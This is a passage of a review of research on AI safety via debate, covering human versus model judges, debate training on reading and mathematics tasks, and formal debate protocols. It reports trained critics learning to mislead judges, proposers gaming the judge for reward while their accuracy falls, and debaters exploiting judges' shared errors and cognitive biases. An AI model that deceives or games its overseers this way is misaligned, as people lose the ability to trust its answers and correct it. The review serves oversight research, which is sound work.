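Because rebuttals did not help, these experiments are harder to connect to the theory of debate, which relies on a series of replies that narrow the disagreement to one small point. If the first criticism settles the matter, there is nothing left to narrow. These results are evidence that criticism helps a judge, but only weak evidence about debate on problems that need many steps. Rebuttals could also become more useful if training teaches models to use them better.

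### Can a model stand in for a human judge?

Most of these experiments used model judges because people are slow and expensive. This is reasonable only if models respond to debates roughly as people do. Khan and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both model and human judges, but consultancy raised it by only 6 points for the model, compared with 18 for people. An experimenter who used only the model would have overestimated debate's advantage over consultancy by more than a factor of two.

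Model judges also have biases. Khan and colleagues found that their judges favored answers because of their position or length. To counter this, they ran each judgment once in each order and set strict word limits. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku significantly favored whichever debater spoke second when the debaters took turns. The questions were about morals and opinions, so the study couldn't measure whether this made the judge less accurate. In the 2024 comparison by Kenton and colleagues, taking turns did not significantly change accuracy.

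The largest recent comparison, by Carro and colleagues in October 2026, collected 507 human judgments and more than 75,000 from models. The questions covered ten developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. Each question paired a true statement with a false one, and nothing was hidden from the judge. Participants first chose a statement and rated their confidence. They then read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single consultant, and chose again.

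Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy left it about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The debate result comes from 92 people and the consultancy result from 80. The remainder of the 507 judgments came from other versions of the experiment.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the start | 38 of 92 | 41 of 80 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
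| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right at the end | 53 of 92 | 39 of 80 |

Consultancy corrected 16 of the 39 people who started out wrong, a slightly larger share than debate corrected (19 of 54). But consultants talked 18 of 41 people out of a right answer, compared with only 4 of 38 in debates. In this experiment, the opponent mainly protected people who were already right. Consultancy also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, even though accuracy did not improve.

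The 16-point gain may be an overestimate. Two other groups read the same kind of debate and then discussed it with other people or with models. Before the discussion, their accuracy had risen by 11.0 and 3.8 points, and neither increase was significant after correction for multiple tests. The main debate group also had the lowest starting accuracy of the three, which left it the most room to improve.

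The model judges had a very different starting point. The table shows results for the five commercial models when the experimenters assigned them no beliefs.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
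| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

GPT-5.2 improved, and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, but not significantly at the 5% level. The other three hardly changed. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller open model, fell significantly, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Even after debate, people were right far less often than any of the commercial models, so these figures don't show that people are better judges. The commercial models had probably learned most of the facts in training. A judge who starts at 85% can gain at most 15 points and lose up to 85, while a person who starts near 41% can gain about 59 and lose about 41. The experiment therefore mostly tested two different questions, whether debate could correct people and whether it could mislead models.

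To weaken the model judges, Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold a true or a false general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. This brought average starting accuracy close to 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4's still did not improve.

But an average of 50% can hide large differences. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91% of the time when told to hold the true belief and 13% of the time when told to hold the false one. People who came to the experiment with true beliefs were right 62% of the time, and those who came with false beliefs 20% of the time. They were also much less confident than the model. A model playing a skeptic is told both to stay in character and to change its mind if the arguments are good enough, and how it balances these instructions may have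 little to do with how a real skeptic thinks.

For now, a model judge seems useful for finding problems and comparing versions of a method cheaply, but not for estimating how much debate would help people. Its estimates can be wrong in either direction. The model in the reading experiment exaggerated debate's advantage over consultancy, while Claude Sonnet 4 showed no advantage from debate on questions where people seemed to benefit.

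### Which gap resembles the real one

People supervising a superhuman system would lack both information and skill. Kenton and colleagues (2024) argue that experiments should reproduce a gap in many abilities, including reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. Hiding a story from the judge reproduces only the gap in information, which is probably the easiest to overcome because a debater can quote the missing passage.

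Advanced systems would have no text to quote for much of what they know. Khan and colleagues note that models learn things in training that they may be unable to cite and that no tool can easily verify. The technology questions are closer to this situation because the debaters relied on what they knew and could make false statements about history. People judged only 57.6% of those questions correctly, compared with 88% when software checked the quotations. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference in accuracy to the quotations, but the results suggest that checkable evidence is important to debate's success.

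The programming problems and puzzles probably come closest to a gap in skill, because the judge sees everything and still can't reliably tell whether an answer is right. But those experiments had no human judges, and a judge that works through a program or a grid puzzle step by step can often confirm a criticism. The technology questions had human judges but were questions of fact that required little reasoning. None of these studies gave human judges long problems that they could not work through themselves.

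The size of the gap between judge and debaters matters as well as its type. When no information was hidden from the judge, the weakest judges (Gemma 7B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B) gained nothing from debate or got worse. This fits Irving's guess that debate only works if the judge's ability is above some threshold. It doesn't show whether people are above that threshold, because people and small language models fail to follow arguments for different reasons, and the threshold might rise as debaters get stronger.

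Irving has complained that many studies of this kind were too small to detect the problems that matter. Khan and colleagues limited each debate transcript to 900 words, and the debaters in the technology experiment had 100 words per turn. The physics arguments that led to the discovery of obfuscated arguments had dozens of steps, so debates this short could hardly have revealed that problem.

The small number of debates is also a limitation. Suppose a dishonest debater has a trick that would win one debate in a hundred. An experiment with 92 debates would have about a 40% chance of missing it. If the trick appeared once, it would look like an ordinary mistake by the judge. But a debater in training plays very many games and gets a reward each time the trick works, so it could learn to use the trick whenever possible.

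## What changes when debaters are trained to win

Most of the debates so far used models not trained to debate. In two 2026 experiments on mathematics problems, models trained through debate gave more accurate answers than models trained without a critic. But the critics also learned to mislead the judge, and in one experiment the judge's verdicts became much worse.

### What prompting can't show

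The theory of debate assumes that debaters have practiced winning. A model that is only prompted to debate argues the way its earlier training taught it to, and it has usually had little practice at lying. Kenton and colleagues saw this in a 2026 study when they instructed a model to give wrong answers to mathematics problems. At first it made clumsy leaps in its reasoning and sometimes mentioned that it was supposed to be wrong. A judge who can spot these lies might still miss those of a model with more practice.

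Training soon overrode the instruction. The model went back to solving the problems and reached about the same peak accuracy as a model without the instruction, probably because correct solutions were an easier way to win. This is encouraging, but Kenton and colleagues call it a mild test, since a learned habit of deception might be harder to train away than an instruction in the prompt.

Instructions to be honest also lost their effect during training. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. It often conceded that a solution was right early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic whose prompt told it to attack. An experiment that only prompted the critic, without training it, would have measured honesty that training removes.

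In *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking* (2026), Wells, Velja and colleagues describe prompts and initial weights as determining where training starts, and the rules of the game and the judge as determining where it goes. An experiment with prompted models shows only the starting point and perhaps the direction of the first step. Generating many arguments and keeping the best goes further, but it finds only behavior that the model already shows occasionally. If a trick turns up in one speech in a million, picking the best of 16 will almost never find it. Reinforcement learning can reach it through a series of small changes, each earning slightly more reward.

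### Training on hidden stories

Anthropic trained debaters in 2023 but found no significant gain in judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first positive result a year later, using the familiar reading questions with the story hidden from the judge. Their debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and their judge was GPT-4-Turbo. They tuned the judge on human verdicts from earlier debates because the standard version agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

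At each turn, the debater in training wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The team played out the debate after each speech and scored it by the judge's final confidence in that side. They then adjusted the model to make the higher-scoring speech more likely, a technique called direct preference optimization. They did this in two rounds, each adding 7,512 pairs of speeches.

The trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates, and judges were 4 percentage points more accurate when they judged the trained version. Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive, but their training did not make judges more accurate. After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. Consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech repeated the first.

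Averaged over all stages of training, judges were right 68% of the time with one consultant and 77% of the time with debate. Two other comparisons help explain the gap. Combining separate verdicts on two consultants, one for each answer, gave 72%, and letting the judge read both consultants side by side gave 75%. Seven of debate's nine extra points therefore came from the judge seeing both sides together, without either side answering the other.

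The experiment put little pressure on the judge, GPT-4-Turbo. Its only disadvantage was that it didn't have the story, and it was far more capable than the 8-billion-parameter debaters, so they were unlikely to find arguments that would confuse it.

### Training on mathematics problems

In the two 2026 studies, the judge had all the information but was a weaker model than the debater. One model played both proposer and critic, the roles that Elasky and colleagues gave to prompted models. The proposer earned more if the judge accepted its solution, and the critic earned more if the judge rejected it. Both teams compared debate with training the proposer alone against the same judge, and with training it directly on the true answers. Training on the true answers should give the best possible result.

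| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | Harder levels of MATH, a standard set of competition problems | Private set at about the level of a US olympiad qualifier |
| Limit on the critic | 768 tokens per message | 50 to 150 words |
| Accuracy without a critic | Rose, but less than with debate | Peaked at 72.6%, then fell |
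| Accuracy with a critic | Rose throughout | Peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that |
| Judge's verdicts with a critic | Much worse after about 50 steps in the longer debates | Stable for much longer than without a critic |

When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer without a critic, it learned to influence the judge instead of solving the problem. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge kept working through the solutions step by step. Debate closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training without a critic and training on true answers, which peaked at 77.3%.

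The gain in peak accuracy is only two points, but the later stability matters more because on tasks without an answer key, nobody would know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

Part of that stability may come from gentler training. To keep the two-player game stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions. A model that learns more slowly would also take longer to start exploiting the judge. But the debaters seem to have stopped improving well before the end of training, which counts against this explanation. In matches between earlier and later versions, the proposer improved steadily for about 40% of the run and the critic for about 25%. After that, later versions had no consistent advantage.

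### Why one critic misled the judge and the other mostly didn't

In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to harshly condemn every solution, even correct ones. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the proposer kept improving.

This is possible because training compares each solution with the model's other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the critic's objections lead the judge to accept only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still earn more reward on average, so the proposer learns to produce them. The signal disappears only if the judge rejects both kinds equally often. Wells and colleagues suggest that a dishonest critic may be acceptable if people will use only the proposer's answers. That seems risky, because the critic is practicing deception with the same weights that the proposer uses.

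Wells and colleagues blame two features of the game. The critic has no incentive to be honest, and it speaks last. Both were also true of Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, where the judge held up, so these features can't be the whole explanation. Three other differences probably matter more:

- **The critic's word limit.** In early runs without one, Kenton and colleagues' critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem. They think that exploiting the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players.
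- **The judge's ability.** Flash Lite could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. When Kenton and colleagues stopped it from reasoning before it answered and held its replies to under 50 words, the critic turned mainly to bluffing and the judge was easily swayed. In the other study, the same trouble developed more slowly with a stronger judge.
- **The difficulty of the problems.** Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen3 could already solve most of the MATH problems, which they think led the other team to restrict how long it could reason. If most solutions are correct, a critic that earns reward only for rejections has to attack correct ones.

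The two studies therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. Both found that debate training can make answers more accurate and that critics will exploit a judge if they can. They differ mainly in how well their setups limited that exploitation.

The 150-word limit may be too short to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues also found that honest persuasion is hard to learn. When they used true answers to reward a critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so fairly well, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict.

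Rebuttals look more useful here than they did in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, who did not study their value in training. When Kenton and colleagues let the proposer answer the critic in front of the weakened judge, verdicts and accuracy both improved, and accuracy nearly matched its level in the shorter debate with the normal judge. In the study by Wells and colleagues, judging was worst in debates that also included a rebuttal, but there the critic spoke again after it. Who has the last word may therefore matter more than the number of turns.

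### Does the critic need training too?

Debate is supposed to work because the critic improves along with the proposer. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested this without changing any weights, by generating many outputs and keeping those that did best with the judge. The debaters were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the tasks were programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs. Extra rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit. But optimizing both debaters worked no better, within the margin of error, than optimizing the proposer against a fixed critic.

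Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from preliminary runs in which fixed critics did no better than no critic. They consider it essential to train the proposer and critic together. The results probably differ because selection keeps the proposer close to its original behavior, which a fixed critic can still handle, while reinforcement learning can lead the proposer to solutions whose flaws a fixed critic misses. Wells and colleagues did not include a fixed critic, so their results can't settle the disagreement.

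*Quantilized Debate and Consultancy in Image Environments* found that debate lost its advantage over consultancy once the judge was also trained.

### Short runs and long ones

These were all fairly small experiments. Arnesen and colleagues used about 15,000 pairs of speeches. Wells and colleagues trained for about 100 steps of 512 debates each, at roughly $250 per run, and their main results come from a single random seed. Kenton and colleagues pooled four debate runs with slightly different settings and compared them with three runs without a critic. They report progress as a percentage of the run, so its length is hard to compare with the 100 steps in Wells and colleagues' experiment.

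A short training run can mislead. If Wells and colleagues had stopped at step 50, they would have missed most of the decline in the judge's verdicts. They also never saw accuracy fall without a critic, which was the problem debate solved in the other study. Accuracy might have fallen later, or the task might have been too easy for it to fall. Formulas exist for this kind of over-optimization, but neither team fitted one to its runs.

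The number of steps is also a poor measure of how far training has gone. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of their training problems, the same changes took fewer steps, and rewards carried over less well to new problems. This drop was much larger for a model learning from true answers than for one learning to satisfy the judge. They attribute the difference to the judge having similar weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems. If so, a model that discovers a weakness on a few problems can exploit it on almost any other.

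As in the physics debates, a bad result is easier to interpret than a good one. Further training gives debaters no incentive to drop a dishonest strategy that earns reward, but even after a good result, they could still learn a new one. Arnesen and colleagues mention obfuscated arguments as a possibility.

Training can also fail to find the strategies that the theory predicts. Guan and Hou trained language models on prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to avoid obfuscated arguments, in *When Debate Fails* (2026). They matched the rewards carefully to the theory, but the agents still settled into degenerate strategies. A debater can't learn from training that a kind of argument wins if it never tries it. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists a guarantee of exploration among the assumptions that a safety argument based on debate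 would need.

### When judges share the same mistakes

If a judge makes the same mistake whenever a certain kind of claim comes up, debaters can learn to make such claims. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

The judge's errors are most dangerous when each round narrows the debate to one disputed claim and the judge rules only on the last one. A judge who is wrong about 1% of claims could then be wrong in far more than 1% of debates, because a dishonest debater can steer toward claims the judge gets wrong. Testing the judge on randomly chosen claims would show only the 1% error rate.

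People do make errors that a debater can exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater used an argument designed to exploit a common cognitive bias. That debater won 121 of 196 judgments, and judges correctly identified afterwards which debater had done this in only 59 cases. Judges who looked for inconsistencies sided with that debater in only two of eight cases, which is promising, but eight cases are too few to rely on.

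One response is to design debates that tolerate errors. In *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight* (2025), Irving assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim, and Bob, who attacks it, may tamper with a limited part of the judging. Alice's claim has to survive the tampering, so it can't depend on a few answers that might be mistaken.

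Voudouris and colleagues suggest using several diverse judges. If seven judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about 3% of the time. But a debater who finds a blind spot they all share can win every time.

Carro and colleagues tested juries on their technology questions. When they grouped human judges' verdicts and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028). For three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the same method gave a small gain that was not significant, and expanding the panel to seven did not reliably help. Discussion slightly lowered the accuracy of seven copies, from 50.9% to 48.1%, but raised the accuracy of seven varied judges from 58.3% to 64.3%. The varied judges differed in both underlying model and assigned persona, so either could explain the gain. They did not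 test simple voting among varied models.

Different models may make too many of the same mistakes for combining them to help much. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well every three-judge panel drawn from five small models could tell whether answers were correct. The best panel scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes.

A jury would have to work against debaters trained to persuade it, and neither study tested this. Arnesen and colleagues' results give some indication of what might happen. They took arguments written for their GPT-4-Turbo judge and showed them to GPT-4o, which they had not used as a judge in training. The two judges agreed almost perfectly on which debaters were stronger, with a correlation of 0.98, but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Some of what the consultants had learned evidently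 worked only on the judge they trained with, so adding a second judge would have weakened its effect. But debaters trained against both judges would look for arguments that persuade both, and a jury can't protect against those arguments if they are false.

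## Reaching large problems with synthetic argument graphs and proofs

Researchers have two ways to study debate on problems too large for anyone to check. They can prove that a set of debate rules rewards honesty on every problem of a certain kind, however large. They can also simulate debates on artificial networks of arguments, where they know the right answer because they built the network.

The proofs are further along than the simulations, which are newer. The proofs now include a protocol that handles obfuscated arguments, though it accepts only arguments that don't depend too sensitively on their parts. None of the simulations simulates a debate yet.

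### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues proved the first result of this kind in 2018. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one agent can propose a solution, this judge can settle any question in NP, the class of questions whose solutions are easy to check. Each further turn of debate lets the judge settle harder questions. With polynomially many turns and optimal play, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

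Their example is counting primes. Testing whether one number is prime is quick, but there are about 10^30 numbers with up to 100 binary digits, far too many to test one by one. In a debate, Alice states the total and Bob narrows the dispute by halving the range. Suppose she says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. Alice says that four of them are below 8, which leaves three from 8 to 15. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second.
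2. Alice says that there is one prime from 8 to 11, which leaves two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the second count again.
3. Alice says that there is one prime in the pair 12 and 13, which leaves one in the pair 14 and 15. Bob challenges the last pair.
4. Alice has to name 14 or 15 as a prime. She names 15, and the judge finds that it is divisible by 3.

Alice could have put the error somewhere else, but she could not have removed it, because if a total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Halving takes four rounds for 16 numbers and only about 100 for 10^30. The judge adds a few counts and tests one number.

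Bob's job is much harder than the judge's, because he has to know the correct counts to know which half to challenge. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, but Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. If Bob has limited power, he may know that the total is wrong without knowing which half contains the error. This is the obfuscated argument problem that Barnes and Christiano encountered in their physics debates.

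Later work under the same assumption shows that the judge has to read very little of a debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and the two inputs to it. For a computation with a million steps, that comes to 23 bits. This saves human time, but it doesn't help if Bob can't find the wrong step.

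### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for debaters with unlimited computing power. Its protocol covers questions that people could answer, in principle, by following a long written procedure in which some steps call for human judgment. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than carrying out the procedure once, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments needed to decide the debate doesn't grow with the length of the procedure.

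They give the example of reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice finds the studies, discards any with clear flaws, and analyzes the rest. She writes out every step with its evidence and estimates how many people would agree with each judgment. Suppose she discards a study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would see the flaw. If Bob objects, raters look at that one question. Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise Bob does.

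An obfuscated argument fails here because Alice has to write out every step, and Bob has enough computing power to check them all and find any flaw.

The guarantee assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately. When those judgments vary from person to person, it also assumes that small errors in them don't add up. Formally, the procedure has to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of each judgment changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgments needed grows with K², so the protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

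A fixed number of judgments can still be large. With K = 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million samples of human judgment to settle one disputed step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also proved the theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs, using different constants. The result is about how the number of samples grows, and a practical version would have to use far fewer.

The more basic limitation is that Alice has to write the whole argument in a form people could check, whereas in the prime-counting debate she only had to justify the counts that Bob challenged. For a large piece of software, she would have to document why every part works. A very capable system might also reach a correct answer that has no checkable argument of manageable length.

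### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brings back the narrowing and changes the critic's task. Bob now only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for it.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims that together would establish it.
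3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Alice picks the subclaim she wants to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. The chosen subclaim becomes the topic of the next round. In the last round, human judgment shows whether Bob's probability was right.

Alice earns a reward at the start if Bob's estimate favors her answer. After that, she earns more by catching Bob in an inconsistency, such as giving a claim a probability that doesn't fit those he then gives its parts. Her reward is proportional to the size of his error, and she loses if she gets its direction wrong.

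Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Under the older rules, Bob had to choose one to attack and would usually choose a true one. Now he can reject the conclusion without locating the flaw, by saying that exactly one subclaim is false and giving each a 10% chance of being false. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she will probably pick a true subclaim, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten parts again in the next round, he will be off by about one point, so she gains almost nothing from the tactic.

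The main theorem has two parts. First, whatever strategy a dishonest Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that holds her average reward to little more than her correct answers alone would have earned, and it takes him only a limited amount of extra computation. Second, an honest Alice can secure a minimum reward against any Bob if she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable. Together, these results mean that Alice does best by answering correctly. The guarantee is about average rewards in training, and the judge can still be wrong in a particular debate.

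### What stability means

An argument is ρ-stable if small errors in its parts cause at most ρ times as much error in its conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related.

Suppose eight of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of the studies find this. The claim is false if at least two of the eight are mistaken. If two are always mistaken but nobody knows which, each of the eight has a 25% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is wrong 100% of the time. The error has grown by a factor of four, so ρ is 4.

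Suppose an argument has 100 steps that all have to be true, and exactly one is false. If any step is equally likely to be the false one, each has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ is 100. If at least ten steps had to fail before the conclusion did, ρ would be 10. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a follow-up from October 2026, studies the same quantity, which mathematicians call fractional block sensitivity.

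The protocol needs stability because a dishonest Bob can treat a sound argument as if it were obfuscated. Suppose all 100 steps are true, but he says that exactly one is false and that each is 99% likely to be true. Alice can show at most that his estimate for each step is off by one percentage point. An honest Bob would give the same numbers for an argument with a hidden flaw. Because the two cases look the same under the protocol, it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol still rejects false claims, though it also rejects true claims that have only fragile arguments.

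That drawback could be serious in mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof. They suggest checking mathematical subclaims by computer and keeping the debate for questions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This seems sensible for a question about a drug, but many practical questions mix the two kinds. Whether a program works is one example, because it can pass hundreds of tests and still fail because of one line.

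### How much the theorem promises

Bob's extra computation is modest only if each claim is split into few subclaims. The bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. Using fewer subclaims requires more rounds, and Alice's guaranteed reward shrinks with each round. With five levels of splitting, her reward is 1/64 if ρ is 2 but 1/4,096 if ρ is 4, which would be hard to detect in noisy training.

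The proof also doesn't provide a way to train Bob. It constructs his strategy with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so it shows that a good strategy exists but not that training will find it. Guan and Hou tried to train this protocol using models with one to eight billion parameters, and failed. The prover often produced subclaims that had little to do with the original claim, and in a sample debate the estimator's guesses stayed near 50%. They kept the debates shallow and never tested an obfuscated argument, so their failure is weak evidence against the protocol.

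Theorems can also be wrong. The first version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, using the probability of each subclaim given the others. Three researchers, who are now coauthors of the paper, found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

Even a correct theorem guarantees only what it states. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the possibility that debaters could argue honestly, follow every rule and still use the transcript to disclose information they shouldn't.

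### Whether a second debater is necessary

If real arguments are stable, one AI system might be enough to replace a debate between two. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two equally capable systems, at least one of which is truthful. They designed protocols in which a single system proves its answer to a judge. One kind applies when the argument is stable, meaning that the answer would stay the same even if a small fraction ε of the human judgments behind it were wrong. The judge can then check only a sample of those judgments. In the most efficient version, the number of checks grows with 1/ε, regardless of how many judgments the full computation involves.

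This doesn't work when an answer depends on every judgment being right, because a judge with only one system to question then has to check them all. Doubly-efficient debate can handle such cases when the judgments are definite, because Bob points to the wrong one. A second debater therefore seems most valuable for fragile arguments whose flaws an expert can find. If nobody can find the flaw in a fragile argument, none of these protocols can distinguish it from a sound one.

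Chen and colleagues think it natural to assume that a few wrong judgments won't change the answer. People make mistakes, so an answer that depends on every judgment being right isn't worth much, and researchers could often add redundancy by asking several people the same question. As with juries of judges, though, redundancy doesn't help against mistakes that everyone shares.

### Simulating arguments instead

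Nobody has measured how stable real arguments are, and it is hard to write a research question as a formal procedure. In August 2026, researchers proposed synthetic scalable oversight, which replaces these formal assumptions with a simulation. They would generate large random graphs that resemble real networks of claims, train tiny agents to argue inside them, and see which rules lead to the truth. The graphs can be any size, and the researchers would know the right answers because they generated the graphs.

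In the only version run so far, agents collaborate on mathematics. Each statement in the graph is either true or false, and the agents don't know which. Links show how much proving one statement would help prove another. An agent sees a small part of the graph and can try to prove a statement, estimate whether it is true, propose a new one, or publish what it has found. The environment simulates the outcome, so the agents do no real mathematics.

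The models had fewer than 10,000 parameters in total, and dozens of full training runs took minutes on eight graphics processors. This made it practical to search automatically for better rules. A second network, with fewer than 500 parameters, turned the agents' signals to one another into rewards. The researchers tried about 4,000 versions of this network, training new agents with each. Agents trained with the best version proved target theorems more efficiently than agents trained under three hand-written sets of rules: a shared reward for every target proved, a prediction market, and a reward for proving any statement.

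The rules the search found are hard to interpret, and the researchers have not yet tested them with language models doing real mathematics. Searching for the highest score also favors rules that exploit quirks of the simulation. The experiment shows that the search works in simulation, but not yet that its results are useful elsewhere.

### The proposed debate version

The proposed simulation of debate uses a graph in which each node is a claim, one claim is the topic, and the links represent how the judge thinks claims bear on one another. The debaters see the whole graph and take turns revealing claims, and the judge uses only the revealed part to work out how likely the topic is to be true. The truth is defined as the verdict the judge would reach after seeing every claim in the graph. A more elaborate version would search for debate rules in the same way as the mathematics experiment,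 and the researchers ask whether that search might produce something like prover-estimator debate without being given it.

If the judge has a bias that no argument can change, the simulation counts the biased verdict as the truth. Obfuscated arguments also can't arise, because debaters who see the whole graph always know where the flaw in an argument is. The researchers suggest letting debaters discover arguments gradually, as the agents in the mathematics version do, which might make obfuscated arguments possible.

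### When a longer debate gives a better answer

Kovařík and Carey had already analyzed the simplest case in 2019, where every argument bears directly on the topic and none affects the others. This case is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a claim is true to the probability that it is false. A log-odds of zero means a probability of 50%, and each independent argument adds to the log-odds or subtracts from it.

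Suppose a judge starts at 50%, or log-odds of 0. There are three arguments for a claim, each adding 1 to the log-odds, and ten against it, each subtracting 0.4. All the arguments together give 3 - 4 = -1, or 27%, so the claim is probably false. In a debate with two arguments per side, the judge hears 2 - 0.8 = 1.2, or 77%, and sides with the wrong debater. The table shows what happens in longer debates if a debater who runs out of arguments makes irrelevant points.

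| Arguments per side | Log-odds | Judge's probability | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 65% | 38 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 77% | 50 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 86% | 59 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 73% | 46 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 55% | 28 |
| 8 | -0.2 | 45% | 18 |
| 10 | -1.0 | 27% | 0 |

The error grows until the supporter runs out of arguments, then shrinks to zero. The judge would have made a smaller error after hearing no arguments than after hearing seven per side. An experimenter who tested only one to three arguments per side would conclude that longer debates are worse, and one who tested only five to ten would conclude the opposite.

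The judge's error in log-odds is the difference between the evidence that each side has left unsaid. After two arguments per side, the supporter has 1 left and the opponent has 3.2, so the judge is off by 2.2. The error arises because the opponent's case consists of many small points and the debate was too short to cover them all, not because either side lied or played badly.

A judge can sometimes tell that a debate has been too short. Suppose the judge knows that there are 13 arguments and that both sides present their strongest first. After two per side, nine are left, and each is at most as strong as the last one that side presented. If all nine favored the opponent, the log-odds would fall to -2.4, and if all favored the supporter, they would rise to 10.2. The right answer could therefore be anything from 8% to nearly 100%, so the judge should not trust the 77%.

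### Where the graphs come from

Small changes to the graph can reverse the result. Suppose the opponent can make a summary claim that carries the weight of five weak arguments and adds nothing once the judge has heard them all, so the true answer is still 27%. With two moves per side, the opponent can now subtract 2.4 instead of 0.8, and the judge ends at 40%, on the same side of 50% as the true answer. Whether short debates work in this example depends on whether such summaries exist and whether the judge would believe them.

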